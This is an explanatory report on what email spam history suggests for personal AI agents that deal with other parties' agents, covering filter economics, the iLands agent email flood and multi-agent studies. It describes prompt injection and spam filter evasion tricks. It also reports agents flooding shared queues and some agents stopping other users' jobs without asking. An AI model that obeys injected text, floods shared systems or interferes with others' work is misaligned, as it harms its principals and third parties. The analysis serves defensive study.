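# What the history of email spam predicts for AI agents that face other AI agents

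## The basics of email spam, filters and AI agents

Email spam is unwanted email sent in bulk to people the sender has no relationship with. For about thirty years, spammers have looked for ways past filters, the programs that sort mail, and developers have kept changing the filters in response. Spam never stopped, but email stayed usable. In the autumn of 2026, millions of people signed up for personal AI agents, which send messages, browse the web and pay for things on their users' behalf. These agents are starting to deal with agents that work for someone else, whose interests may be quite different. The history of spam is one of the longest records of automated systems working against each other on an open network, so it is a reasonable place to look for what might happen next. How much it can predict depends on why email was so easy to abuse and whether agents face the same conditions.

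### How an email travels

Suppose Alice, whose address ends in a.example, writes to Bob at b.example. Her mail program passes the message to a server at her mailbox provider, the company (such as Google or Microsoft) that receives and stores her email. That server looks up b.example in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory, and finds the name of the machine that accepts Bob's mail. It connects to that machine, and the two communicate using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, or SMTP. One command gives the sender's address, another gives the recipient's, and the text of the message follows. Bob's provider either refuses the message or stores it until Bob's mail program collects it.

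Alice can email Bob without his permission. She needs only his address, and her provider needs no contract with his. The original form of SMTP also has no step in which Bob's provider checks that the message really comes from Alice. Her side fills in the sender's address, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope, and also controls the separate "From" line that Bob sees. The receiving server can directly observe the IP address, or network number, of the machine that connects to it.

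Even the IP address could mislead. *homeless vikings* (2006), Josephsen's short history of the fight against spam, describes how complaints and address-based filtering had pushed spammers by 1996 to send through other people's mail servers. Many servers then would pass on mail from any sender to any recipient, and in 1997 these became known as "open relays". Mail sent through one carried the relay's IP address instead of the spammer's. By 2002 many engineers had decided that the real fault in SMTP was its lack of sender authentication, a technical check that a message comes from the domain it names. Such checks were added later, when email already had users all over the world.

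### What counts as spam, and how much there is

Spam is hard to define because the same text can be spam to one person and welcome to another. Brunton, in *Spam* (2013), quotes the definition that the computer scientists Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam adopted for testing filters: unsolicited, unwanted and indiscriminate email "by a sender having no current relationship with the recipient". The sender's relationship with the recipient mattered a great deal when Cormack and Lynam tried to sort the internal email of Enron, the bankrupt energy-trading company, which a US regulator had made public in 2003. Betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings ended up in the spam pile, but they later suspected that much of this was ordinary office mail. The words of a stock tip don't show whether it is spam, because the same tip could come from an unknown brokerage or from the company's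 own chairman.

The first bulk commercial email went out in 1978, when Gary Thuerk, a representative of the computer maker DEC, sent an advertisement over ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Little spam followed until 1994, when two lawyers named Canter and Siegel posted an advertisement about US green cards to at least 6,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards. According to Josephsen, the first commercial program for sending spam, Floodgate, went on sale in 1995, and by 1996 buyers could choose among four more and also get a list of millions of email addresses.

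Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007), in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*, reported that spam made up roughly 10% of all mail in 1998 and as much as 80% when they wrote. Total email grew exponentially over those years, so the number of spam messages rose much faster than spam's share of mail. Microsoft's Hotmail alone might receive more than a billion spam messages a day.

The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam. The drop from 80% to 45% doesn't establish a decline, because the two figures come from different observers. Kaspersky's figure is based on its own telemetry and counts scams, phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money) and malicious software along with advertising. It also measures spam's share of email, not the total volume. Still, it indicates that nearly every second email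 was spam almost half a century after Thuerk's advertisement.

### Filters, their errors and stabilisation

A filter is a program that decides whether a message reaches its recipient. It makes a false positive when it blocks a legitimate message and a false negative when it lets an unwanted one through. The same terms apply to agents, so a shop that turns away an honest customer's agent has made a false positive.

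Many filters compute a score for how likely a message is to be spam and act once the score passes a threshold. For a given filter, lowering the threshold catches more spam but loses more good mail, and raising it does the reverse. Losing a job offer usually harms the recipient more than receiving an extra advertisement. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe filters that operators therefore configure "very conservatively", to remove a message only when its score indicates that it is almost certainly spam.

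Some arithmetic gives the size of the task. Let *s* be the share of spam in all incoming mail and *m* the fraction of spam that the filter misses, and assume for simplicity that it loses no good mail. Then the share of spam in the inbox is

*sm* / (*sm* + 1 − *s*).

With no filter (*m* = 1) and the 1998 level of spam (*s* = 0.1), the inbox is 10% spam. To keep it at 10% when *s* = 0.8, the filter has to reduce *m* to about 0.028, which means stopping 97 of every 100 spam messages. At Kaspersky's share for 2025, it would have to stop about 86 of every 100. An eightfold rise in the share of spam can therefore leave the user's experience unchanged, as long as the filter continues to stop enough of it.

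That is roughly what happened. Goodman and his co-authors judged in 2007 that spam had become an annoyance "stabilized at a tolerable level" for the end user, although they expected it to swamp people's inboxes without constant new work on filters. This report uses "stabilisation" to mean that abuse continues but what reaches users stays tolerable.

### AI agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses the example of an email from a coworker to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps its user draft a reply, while an agent can receive the email, work out what the user would probably want to say, and send the reply on its own.

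An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The company that runs the agent has its own interests too. Noah Shinn, founder of the agent company Instinct, argues in an interview, Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), that agents funded by advertising would manipulate their users. He plans to take a commission from merchants instead. That removes the advertiser, but the company would still have a financial interest in the user buying something.

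Personal agents spread quickly in the second half of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). By mid-November Muse had reached Australia. Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget* reports that Meta signed up nine local partners there, including the retailer Kogan and the ticket seller Ticketek. OpenAI's agent, Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts its user connects. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots, previously limited to subscribers paying $100 a month, to those paying $20, and to Europe, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

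Some of these agents already talk to each other. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, collects examples from Instinct's users, one of whom had his agent ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code. Because siblings know each other, we can learn little from examples like this about how agents treat a counterpart that nobody vouches for. But the products are not limited to dealings within a family. Meta says users can have Muse "negotiate on their behalf", and Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent* describes a Business Agent that Meta offers to companies. A shopper's agent and a shop's agent will often act for people who have never met.

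Technical standards for such meetings also exist. In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol, in which an agent's operator posts a small public file, the "agent card", listing what the agent can do, where to reach it and what credentials it requires. Another company's agent can read the card and send the agent a task. Google's Agent Payments Protocol followed in September 2025. It uses cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorised, so that a merchant can check that an agent has permission to buy. Together, the protocols give agents with different owners a common way to deal with each other, as SMTP did for mail servers, but unlike SMTP they were designed to handle identity and permission from the start.

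### Bargaining, deception and obstruction

Three kinds of encounters between agents with different principals matter for a comparison with spam. In bargaining, both agents seek a deal but on different terms, as when one tries to buy a hotel room for less and the other tries to sell it for more. In deception, one side gives the other false information or tricks it into doing something its principal would not want. In obstruction, one side blocks, slows or sabotages the other's work.

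Prompt injection is a form of deception specific to AI systems. Someone puts text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and words it so that the agent takes it as an instruction. A plain request can also deceive an agent. Hylak recalls that anyone could ask Meta's AI support assistant to send a password-reset email for any account to an address they chose. He blames the tool's design, which let the requester specify both the account and the destination.

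A single encounter can mix deception, obstruction and bargaining. For example, an agent may lie to get a better price. The history of spam offers plenty of precedent for deception and obstruction, since spammers deceived filters and recipients, and filters obstructed spammers. It offers very little for bargaining, because a filter does not offer a spammer terms and a spammer has nothing that the filter's operator wants.

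### The four conditions behind the arms race

Spam became an arms race because email combined four conditions: access was open, sending was almost free, opponents adapted, and much of the burden fell on others. When one of these conditions also holds for AI agents, the history of spam is evidence about what to expect, but when it doesn't, a defence that failed in email might work.

The design of SMTP created open access. Josephsen traces the whole contest to "the lure of free marketing" and the protocol's lack of security. AI agents are partly open in the same way. An Instinct agent has its own telephone number and mailbox, through which strangers can ordinarily contact it. Muse is more closed. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Meta keeps each user's agent in an isolated virtual machine, a walled-off computer in software, which cuts it off from other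 users' agents. Whatever Muse does online passes through a second system, Sentinel, which lets low-risk tasks go ahead and asks the user before any step with serious consequences. These safeguards should make it hard for one agent to break into another. They offer less protection against misleading messages, because Muse also reads its user's email, and strangers can write to that address. Still, Meta can change the rules for every Muse agent at once, a power nobody ever had over email.

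Permissions are of limited help once agents talk to each other. In Hylak's example, a roommate's agent should be able to find out whether he recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers are in the same list of past orders, so Hylak's agent has to judge each question, much as a spam filter has to judge each message because they all arrive through the same channel.

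Sending one more email costs a spammer almost nothing, but running an agent costs much more. According to Huxiu's account of Instinct, an agent that works around the clock needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an AI that only answers when asked. The price is falling, however. OpenAI told reporters that its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, and Forlini links the cheaper access to Dots to such gains. Muse has a free tier. A person who wants to deceive agents may not even need to run one, since an email with a hidden instruction costs no more to send than any other email. Sending messages to agents is therefore already almost free, but using agents to conduct long negotiations is not yet.

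The condition that agents most clearly meet is that attackers adapt. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that when Hotmail deployed techniques that had worked well on years of stored mail, spammers adjusted within a week. People who attack agents have the same reason to adjust, and they may well do it faster, because a language model can rewrite a failed message without waiting for a programmer. Defenders are already preparing for this. Instinct, for example, separately checks what comes in from outside and what the agent is about to do, partly to catch injected instructions.

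The last condition is that the burden falls on people who did not ask for it. Spam placed what Goodman and his co-authors called an "onerous burden" on tens of thousands of email providers and tens of millions of users. Agents meet this condition too, and each message may put more money at stake. An agent that reads a junk message uses computing that its principal or provider pays for, even if it then ignores the message. If the message fools the agent, the loss can be much larger. A fraudulent email had to persuade a person before it cost that person any money, but an agent with access to a payment card could complete the purchase before a person is involved, unless the system around it requires approval.

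## Why sending in bulk pays, and who bears the cost

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that a thousand advertising letters cost between $250 and $1,000, and that about 2% of recipients respond on average. The retail price of sending spam was a little under $80 per million messages. A letter therefore cost at least 3,000 times as much as a spam email, so a spammer could profit from a response rate at which a mail-order firm would lose money.

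### The spammer's profit

Suppose a spammer sends *N* messages at a cost of *c* each. A filter catches a fraction *f* of them, so *N*(1 − *f*) reach an inbox. A fraction *r* of those lead to a sale, and each sale brings in a margin *m* (no longer the missed fraction from the inbox formula). The spammer's profit is

*N*[(1 − *f*)*rm* − *c*].

The bracket is the profit on each message sent. If it is positive, each extra message adds to the total profit, so the spammer should send as many as possible, but if it is negative, the spammer should send none.

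An improvement in *f* from 99% to 99.9% sounds small. But the spammer's income depends on what gets through, and that falls from one message in 100 to one in 1,000. To make the same number of sales, the spammer now has to send ten times as much. Take a spammer who sells to one in 10,000 people reached, earns $50 per sale and pays $4 per million messages:

| Filter catches | Messages needed for 100 sales | Cost of sending | Profit |
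|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 million | $400 | $4,600 |
| 99.9% | 1 billion | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 billion | $40,000 | −$35,000 |

The spammer breaks even when the filter blocks a fraction *f* = 1 − *c*/(*rm*) of messages, which is 99.92% here. Until the filter reaches that rate, each improvement makes the spammer send more to earn the same money, but beyond it the spammer should give up. If the cost of sending, *c*, halves, the break-even rate rises to 99.96%.

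### What one botnet earned

Spammers don't publish accounts, so for years nobody outside the trade knew *r*. Kanich and colleagues measured it by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely). Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediate machines to the "worker" machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of the intermediate machines and rewrote the orders so that the links in the spam led to websites they had built.

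One of these sites imitated an online pharmacy that Storm advertised, but it could not take payment. Another imitated a page that tricked visitors into installing Storm, but it offered a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it. Storm would have sent the spam anyway, so the researchers did not add to it, and people who clicked reached a safe site. The researchers also added their own test accounts to the mailing lists to see how well different filters worked.

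Over 26 days the pharmacy campaign targeted 347,590,389 addresses. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of the messages, or 24%. The rest failed for reasons such as dead addresses and blocklists. One large blocklist included 81% of the worker machines that reported on deliveries. The site got 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors reached the purchase page. The researchers counted these as sales, which works out to one sale per 12.4 million messages sent.

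The test accounts give real values for *f*. Gmail let 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo 0.00173% and Hotmail none, so all three stopped more than 99.99%. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department stopped about 99.87%. These figures cover a single campaign, and many smaller domains seemed to have no effective filter. A spammer can do without Gmail and Hotmail users as long as enough other people have bad filters, as many of the 28 buyers probably did.

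The 28 purchases would have been worth $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's workers, which would put the whole botnet's pharmacy revenue at around $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. They called this extrapolation "dangerous", and it is, because the same campaign could easily have produced 19 or 40 sales by chance.

At retail prices, the campaign would have lost money. Sending the messages would have cost more than $25,000, and a spammer who worked on commission would have kept about half the revenue, or roughly $1,370. The campaign could have made a profit only if sending cost less than about $4 per million messages, a twentieth of the going rate. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy spam for themselves, partly because its mailing lists closely resembled those for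 the spam that spread Storm. The operators' main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

The owners of the infected computers unknowingly supplied the rest. Storm's *c* was so low because other people bore most of it. Spam also recruited new machines. In one campaign disguised as electronic postcards, Storm targeted 83.7 million addresses and 316 people ran the program. An April Fool version targeted 40.1 million addresses and 225 people ran it. At the scale of the full botnet, this would come to between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

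### Do better filters cause more spam?

If a better filter makes a spammer send ten times as much, filters may be partly to blame for the amount of spam. Plice, Melville and Pavlov argued this in *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* (2009). They compared spammers to fishing crews who share a stock of fish, with the attention of email readers as the stock. Each spammer uses some of it up, and new spammers join until the average one makes no profit. A better filter blocks everyone's messages, so the few that get through arrive in a less crowded inbox and are more likely to be noticed. That raises *r* and makes each delivered message worth more, which, they argued, draws in more spam overall.

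This result depends on the increase in *r* as well as the formula. A spammer who needs a fixed income would send ten times as much after the filter improves. But a spammer who wants as much profit as possible was already sending everything they could at 99%, and a lower return is no reason to send more.

We can work out how large that increase has to be. If spammers keep joining until profits disappear, the bracket is zero, and what all spammers together spend on sending equals what they earn on all their sales. Write *N* for everyone's messages and *S* for everyone's sales. Then *cN* = *mS*, or

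*N* = *mS*/*c*.

For a given margin and cost, the total amount of spam sent is proportional to total sales. Better filters can therefore increase spam only if people buy more from spammers when they see less spam. That could happen where inboxes are so full that people have stopped looking at them, but it is implausible for an inbox that gets three spam messages a week. With better filters, total spam stays the same if people buy the same amount however many offers they see, and falls if they buy less when they see fewer offers.

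Plice, Melville and Pavlov pointed out that spam was growing as filters improved. But the number of people with email was also growing, which raises *S*, and sending had become cheaper, which lowers *c*, so the trend fits their theory and several others.

Filters may also have increased spam in another way. According to Kanich and colleagues, blocklists pushed spammers off their own machines and onto infected ones, which led to the large botnets. Those botnets gave their operators huge sending capacity at other people's expense. A rough comparison shows how far returns could fall without ending the business. In 2003, journalists reported that Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", made sales on 0.036% of ten million messages for a herbal stimulant. Storm's rate five years later was more than 4,000 times lower. The products differ and Carmack's figure is anecdotal, but even a 400-fold drop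 would have bankrupted anyone whose costs had stayed the same.

Plice, Melville and Pavlov drew a practical conclusion that holds despite the weakness in their model. They wanted providers to set up large numbers of convincing fake email accounts that could answer spammers' messages, so that spammers would have to spend money sorting real customers from robots. This lowers *r* and raises *c*. The idea was ambitious in 2009, but a language model can now write such replies easily. The fake customer still has to cost less to run than the spammer loses by dealing with it.

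### What spam costs everyone else

Filters kept inboxes usable, but somebody had to pay for them and for the bandwidth spam used, and people still lost time to the spam that got through. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, well below the often-cited $50 billion. They noted that the cost would have been much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology. Drawing on work by researchers who had infiltrated spammers' operations, they estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised had a combined worldwide gross revenue of around $200 million a year.

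By these estimates, spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in. Rao and Reiley call this the "externality ratio", where an externality is a cost that falls on people outside the deal. If anything, the ratio is too low, because it compares costs in the United States alone with worldwide revenue, before subtracting spammers' expenses. Both estimates are rough, but spam would still be remarkably wasteful even if the ratio were five times too high.

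The ratio also explains why proposals to charge senders are appealing. If spammers had to pay just 1% of the damage Rao and Reiley estimate, it would take all their revenue.

### The iLands emails

In September 2026, AI agents were filling the inboxes of writers and academics with job applications. The agents came from iLands, a platform where people can create an agent and leave it to find paid work online. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports that their offers included fact-checking an article for $20, describing what exposed surveillance cameras had recorded, and explaining what an AI agent is. One agent sent a story tip with the subject "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

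Many of the messages were carefully tailored. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Ernie Smith describes how an agent named Leo Ashford found a myth about the origin of the "404" error on Smith's own 404 page, corrected him, and offered its services as a researcher. Smith received over a dozen such pitches in three days, mostly for about $25. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes an agent called Valdris that wrote to a games site to promote a five-page *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure.

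The agents needed money to keep running. Each action uses tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill for, and an iLands agent can buy more tokens with what it earns. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an email from an agent named Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child. Yun wrote that it ran on a token budget "that drains with every action" and had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20. Its paid listing had received no orders in 26 days. Yun also wrote that it had skipped one publication because of that publication's policy against AI-written submissions.

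Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University who writes about AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all opened with a mention of his research. Some contained only questions, but most were requests for money, either as a donation or as payment for work.

Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, publicly apologised to Sebo. He wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails but that the burden on recipients was "just as real". The company added an unsubscribe option, which Koebler confirmed could stop mail from a single sender or from all of iLands. Tang said iLands was still looking at rate limits, controls to stop contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which presumably means checking whether another agent has already written to the same person.

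If Tang's account is right, this was a new way of producing spam. Many agents, each looking for someone who might pay, emailed the same professor, and Sebo got 40 emails without anyone deciding to send him that many. An agent that wrote to him once did only what a human freelancer might do, and the bulk was visible only from Sebo's inbox or iLands' servers. Limiting how many emails each agent sends would have helped him very little, while a check across agents could have stopped most of the emails. Only someone who can see all the agents can run such a check. iLands can, but if the same agents had run on a thousand people's laptops, no one could have, and there would have been no single domain to block or unsubscribe from.

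The agents also kept sending emails when almost nobody was buying, which the profit formula does not predict. They were probably spending money somebody had already put in. An agent with a budget and no customers may as well spend it on more pitches, however poor the odds. This can't go on forever, but new users can keep funding new agents while the idea is popular.

### Flooding without a spammer

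Agents can also overload a shared system even when they aren't selling anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that were asked to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million job requests, fewer than one in 20,000.

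None of these agents was trying to do harm. An agent lost nothing by repeating a request, and if it waited, another agent might take the slot. The bracketed term for the spammer applies here too, with *c* close to zero, so any chance of success, however small, justifies another try.

The agents' similarity matters because when one decides to ask 30 times a second, the others probably will too. Anthropic's researchers found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice even when they have thousands of options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting a shared software project gave their branches of the code the same name. The researchers expect agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they have different instructions and come from different companies, but still less than people do.

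*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem. Nine jobs were waiting, and the agents chose between an option that could complete six and one that could complete two. In all 24 runs of one condition, where the agents shared a record of an earlier success, every agent picked the larger option, so six jobs got done when eight could have been. The agents did not need to copy each other for this to happen, since the average loss could be explained by each agent choosing independently with the same lopsided probabilities. Something similar may explain how so many iLands agents found Sebo.

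*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether agents could solve this problem by talking to each other. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users wanted something from the same limited resource. The scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings made by personal assistants. The paper compared a single agent that served everyone (a coordinator) with teams of separate agents, one per user, that either could or could not message each other.

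The coordinator did better in all four settings. In the computing setting, it achieved 64% of the best possible value, while teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. The gap was smaller for the software queue, where the coordinator achieved 92% and the teams 81%. In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

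The failures looked quite different from Anthropic's flood. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. So more agents do not always mean more traffic. Under similar pressure on a shared resource, agents may flood it with requests, sit idle or interfere with each other's jobs, depending on their model and tools.

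Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, but most of them need somebody in charge. Adding a lead agent improved the computing teams at every size. In the software queue, Opus 5 teams that had a lead and knew the release manager's priorities reached 97% of the best possible value, above the coordinator, and they did about as well with the priorities alone. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, also above the coordinator. In these settings the agents cooperate and an operator can write the rules. The researchers warn that shared workspaces may not have such a lead or guidance, and strangers' agents on the open internet usually won't have either.

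Another of their remedies, blocking checkout until an agent has read all its messages, would be risky outside a closed group. In the group orders, the relevant request had nearly always been sent before an agent checked out, but it was in that agent's working context only 47% to 67% of the time. With the block in place, the agent honoured the request in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. On an open channel, though, any stranger could hold up a purchase by sending more messages.

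### What a tailored message costs

Sending a tailored pitch costs more than sending ordinary spam, because an agent has to read about the recipient first. Prices vary widely between models, so this estimate uses round figures of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. An agent that reads 20,000 tokens about its target and writes 1,000, including its planning, spends 2.5 cents. If it charges $20, as the iLands fact-checker does, it breaks even at one sale per 800 messages, ignoring the cost of doing the work. Ordinary spam at $80 per million messages would break even at one sale per 250,000 at the same price.

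One sale per 800 messages is a high rate for cold email from an AI agent, and Yun's listing had no orders in 26 days. But the required rate falls in proportion to token prices. If tokens were a seventh of the assumed price, one sale in 5,600 would be enough. That is about the gap OpenAI reported between two of its recent models on everyday tasks. The response rate may also rise once buyers are agents too, because researchers have found that some models tend to choose the first offer.

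If the recipient's agent reads 4,000 tokens for each email, including its own instructions, and writes a 100-token verdict, the recipient pays 0.45 cents, about a fifth of what the sender spent. For every $20 sale the sender makes, 800 recipients pay a total of $3.60. This is much less lopsided than Rao and Reiley's ratio of a hundred to one.

The cost split stops being fair if the sender economises. Ordinary spam costs $80 per million messages to send, and if the recipient's agent reads every message, each one costs the recipient 56 times what it cost the sender. A message can also be written to waste the agent's tokens. If it gets the agent to follow a few links and read 50,000 tokens, the recipient pays 5 cents, twice the cost of even the tailored pitch. It therefore makes sense to put a cheap conventional filter in front of the agent, so that the agent reads only what gets through.

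Human attention remains the most expensive part. Ten seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour comes to about 8 cents, more than either agent spends. If all 800 pitches reach a person, they take up about $67 worth of time for one $20 sale. An agent that handles the pitches without showing them to its user saves the user most of that.

### How much agent spam to expect

Untailored messages aimed at agents cost as little to send as other spam, so their volume should grow with the number of agents worth fooling, and filters will have to stop nearly all of them.

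Tailored pitches for small sums should be much easier to deter. Suppose a message costs 2.5 cents to send, a sale brings in $20, and a filter catches 99.9% of messages. A thousand messages then cost $25 and one gets through, so the sender loses money even if everyone who sees the message buys. Since real response rates are far lower, a weaker filter would also work. Email spammers survived the big providers' filters, which caught more than 99.99% of spam, only because sending was practically free. Pitches like those from iLands will therefore probably come in waves, when a platform or its users are paying for the tokens, and become more common as tokens get cheaper.

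Tailored fraud is more worrying. If a successful deception brings in $2,000 instead of $20, the same sender facing the same 99.9% filter breaks even when one in 80 delivered messages works. Well-researched messages might succeed that often, and they may also be harder to filter because each one can be different. So token costs should push tailored abuse towards targets with more money to lose.

Repeated requests, as in Anthropic's job queue, follow a different rule because the agents are competing for a place and have nothing to sell. The number of requests depends on how many agents want the same thing at once and on what a retry costs. A popular concert sale could draw millions of requests from agents whose users each want two tickets. The ticket seller can prevent this fairly easily by giving each customer a place in a queue and ignoring their further requests, provided it can detect when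 one customer poses as many.

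## How spammers and filters adapted to each other

A spammer can switch to another computer or return address, but every message has to contain an offer that someone can read. In August 2002, the programmer Paul Graham called the message the spammers' "Achilles heel" in *A Plan for Spam*. He argued that spammers had got around every other barrier but would not be able to get around software that could recognise the message itself. Over the following years, spammers found many ways to write messages that people could read but software could not recognise.

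### Word lists and Naive Bayes

The simplest content filter blocks messages that contain words on a list. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes how quickly spammers got around such lists with spellings like "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe". People can still read these, but a program looking for the exact word "Viagra" misses "V1agra". A list also causes false positives, since a friend may well write "free" in an ordinary message.

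Graham's filter learned from examples instead. It counted how often each word occurred in a large collection of spam and a large collection of good mail, and it treated the words in a new message as evidence for one side or the other. Microsoft researchers had started work on similar filters around 1997. The standard method is Naive Bayes, which computes the odds that a message with the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is spam:

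P(spam | words) / P(good | words) = P(spam) / P(good) × [P(*w*₁ | spam) / P(*w*₁ | good)] × … × [P(*w*ₙ | spam) / P(*w*ₙ | good)]

The first factor on the right is the odds that a message is spam before the filter looks at it. If half of all mail is spam, it equals 1. Each of the other factors is a word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in good mail. The method is called "naive" because multiplying these factors assumes that words occur independently of each other. That assumption is false, since "credit" makes "card" more likely, but the method still worked well.

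Suppose a message has "free" in the subject line and "free! pills tonight" in the text. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* gives a spam probability of 97.82% for "free" in a subject line and 91.99% for "free!" in the text, or odds of about 45 to 1 and 11.5 to 1. Suppose also that "pills" is 20 times as common in spam as in good mail, that "tonight" is ten times as common in good mail as in spam, and that half of all mail is spam.

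| Word | Ratio of spam to good mail | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|
| "free" in the subject line | 45 | 45 to 1 |
| "free!" | 11.5 | 518 to 1 |
| "pills" | 20 | 10,350 to 1 |
| "tonight" | 0.1 | 1,035 to 1 |

Odds of 1,035 to 1 mean a 99.9% probability of spam, so the filter blocks the message. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives. But the word "tonight" cut the odds by a factor of ten. Three more words like it would reduce the odds to about 1 to 1, a 50% probability, and a filter that blocks only above 90% would let the message through.

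### Disguised words and innocent words

Misspellings work less well against Naive Bayes than against a list of banned words. Good mail almost never contains "V1agra", so once the filter has trained on a few examples, the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct word. Spammers therefore needed disguises that they could keep changing or that the filter could not detect.

HTML, the formatting language of web pages, gave spammers many ways to disguise words from filters. A spammer could insert an invisible comment in the middle of "free", which split the word in two for the filter but not for the reader. Spammers could also replace a letter with its numeric code, which a mail program displays as the normal letter. A filter could have undone these disguises by processing the HTML as a mail program does, but that took too much computing for a busy mail server.

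Spammers were clearly checking which tricks worked, as Microsoft's measurements at Hotmail show. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent there used numeric codes. Legitimate mail hardly ever encodes an ordinary letter this way, so the disguise was easy to detect. Spammers stopped using it soon after Hotmail and others began to look for it, and by 2004 its share was 0%. There are many ways to split a word with comments or other tags, and some are hard to detect. That trick rose from 7% of Hotmail's spam to 15% over the same period.

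Spammers were also combining tricks. Apache (2004), the software foundation behind the SpamAssassin filter, published notes on a conference talk about Hotmail's spam. The average spam message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 a year later. By then 20% of messages obscured words, and 10% contained links to reputable websites, a trick that was absent the year before. The note-taker concluded that spammers were "putting more work into each spam", but the extra work was in the programming. Once a trick is in the software, using it in another million messages takes almost no extra work.

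Spammers exploited the Naive Bayes formula directly by adding innocent words, which at first they pasted in from a dictionary. In April 2004 a member of a network operators' mailing list predicted that they would move on to grammatical text, and Vierling (2004) replied that they already had. Some spam put the advertisement in an image and filled the text with recent newswire stories.

### Matching, random text and images

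Another kind of filter compares each message with known spam. Mailbox providers set up trap addresses that no legitimate sender had reason to use, and blocked mail that resembled what arrived there. This works well alongside a filter that learns from words, because a spammer who gets one message past the word filter can't send it to millions of people before the matching filter starts blocking the copies.

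So spammers made every copy different. Storm, the botnet whose earnings Kanich and colleagues measured, did this with templates. Its operators sent the worker machines a template and lists of words to fill the gaps, and each machine composed its own variants.

AOL made its matching filter harder to defeat by adding random words to spam. The basic method picks out the words in a message that also appear on a fixed list and computes a short code from them. Two messages with the same code probably come from the same campaign. A random word changes the code only if it is on the list. AOL therefore made several lists by deleting random entries from the original, and used each list to compute a separate code for a message. A word that changes one code may be missing from another list, so at least one code is likely to still match.

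Image spam evaded both kinds of filter. The advertisement was a picture of text, which the filters could not read, and the message's actual text was random enough to avoid matching known spam and harmless enough to pass a word filter. At first spammers kept the pictures on websites and linked to them. When providers blocked images from the web, spammers put the pictures inside the messages. Filter developers then compared the pictures with known spam images, so spammers altered each picture slightly, and some cut it into pieces that the recipient's mail program put back together.

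As of 2007, software that reads text in images was still too slow for mail servers. When providers blocked web images, spammers could still send image spam, but it took more bandwidth. They had to embed the picture in every message, whereas a linked picture is downloaded only if someone opens the message.

Some researchers tried filters that processed a message as a stream of characters or bits instead of words, so splitting or misspelling a word was a much less effective disguise. These compression filters built one statistical model of spam and one of good mail, then checked which model could store a new message in less space. In tests, they beat the usual learning methods. But their models were large and could contain pieces of people's real mail, which made them hard for a big provider to use.

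### Rehearsal and retraining

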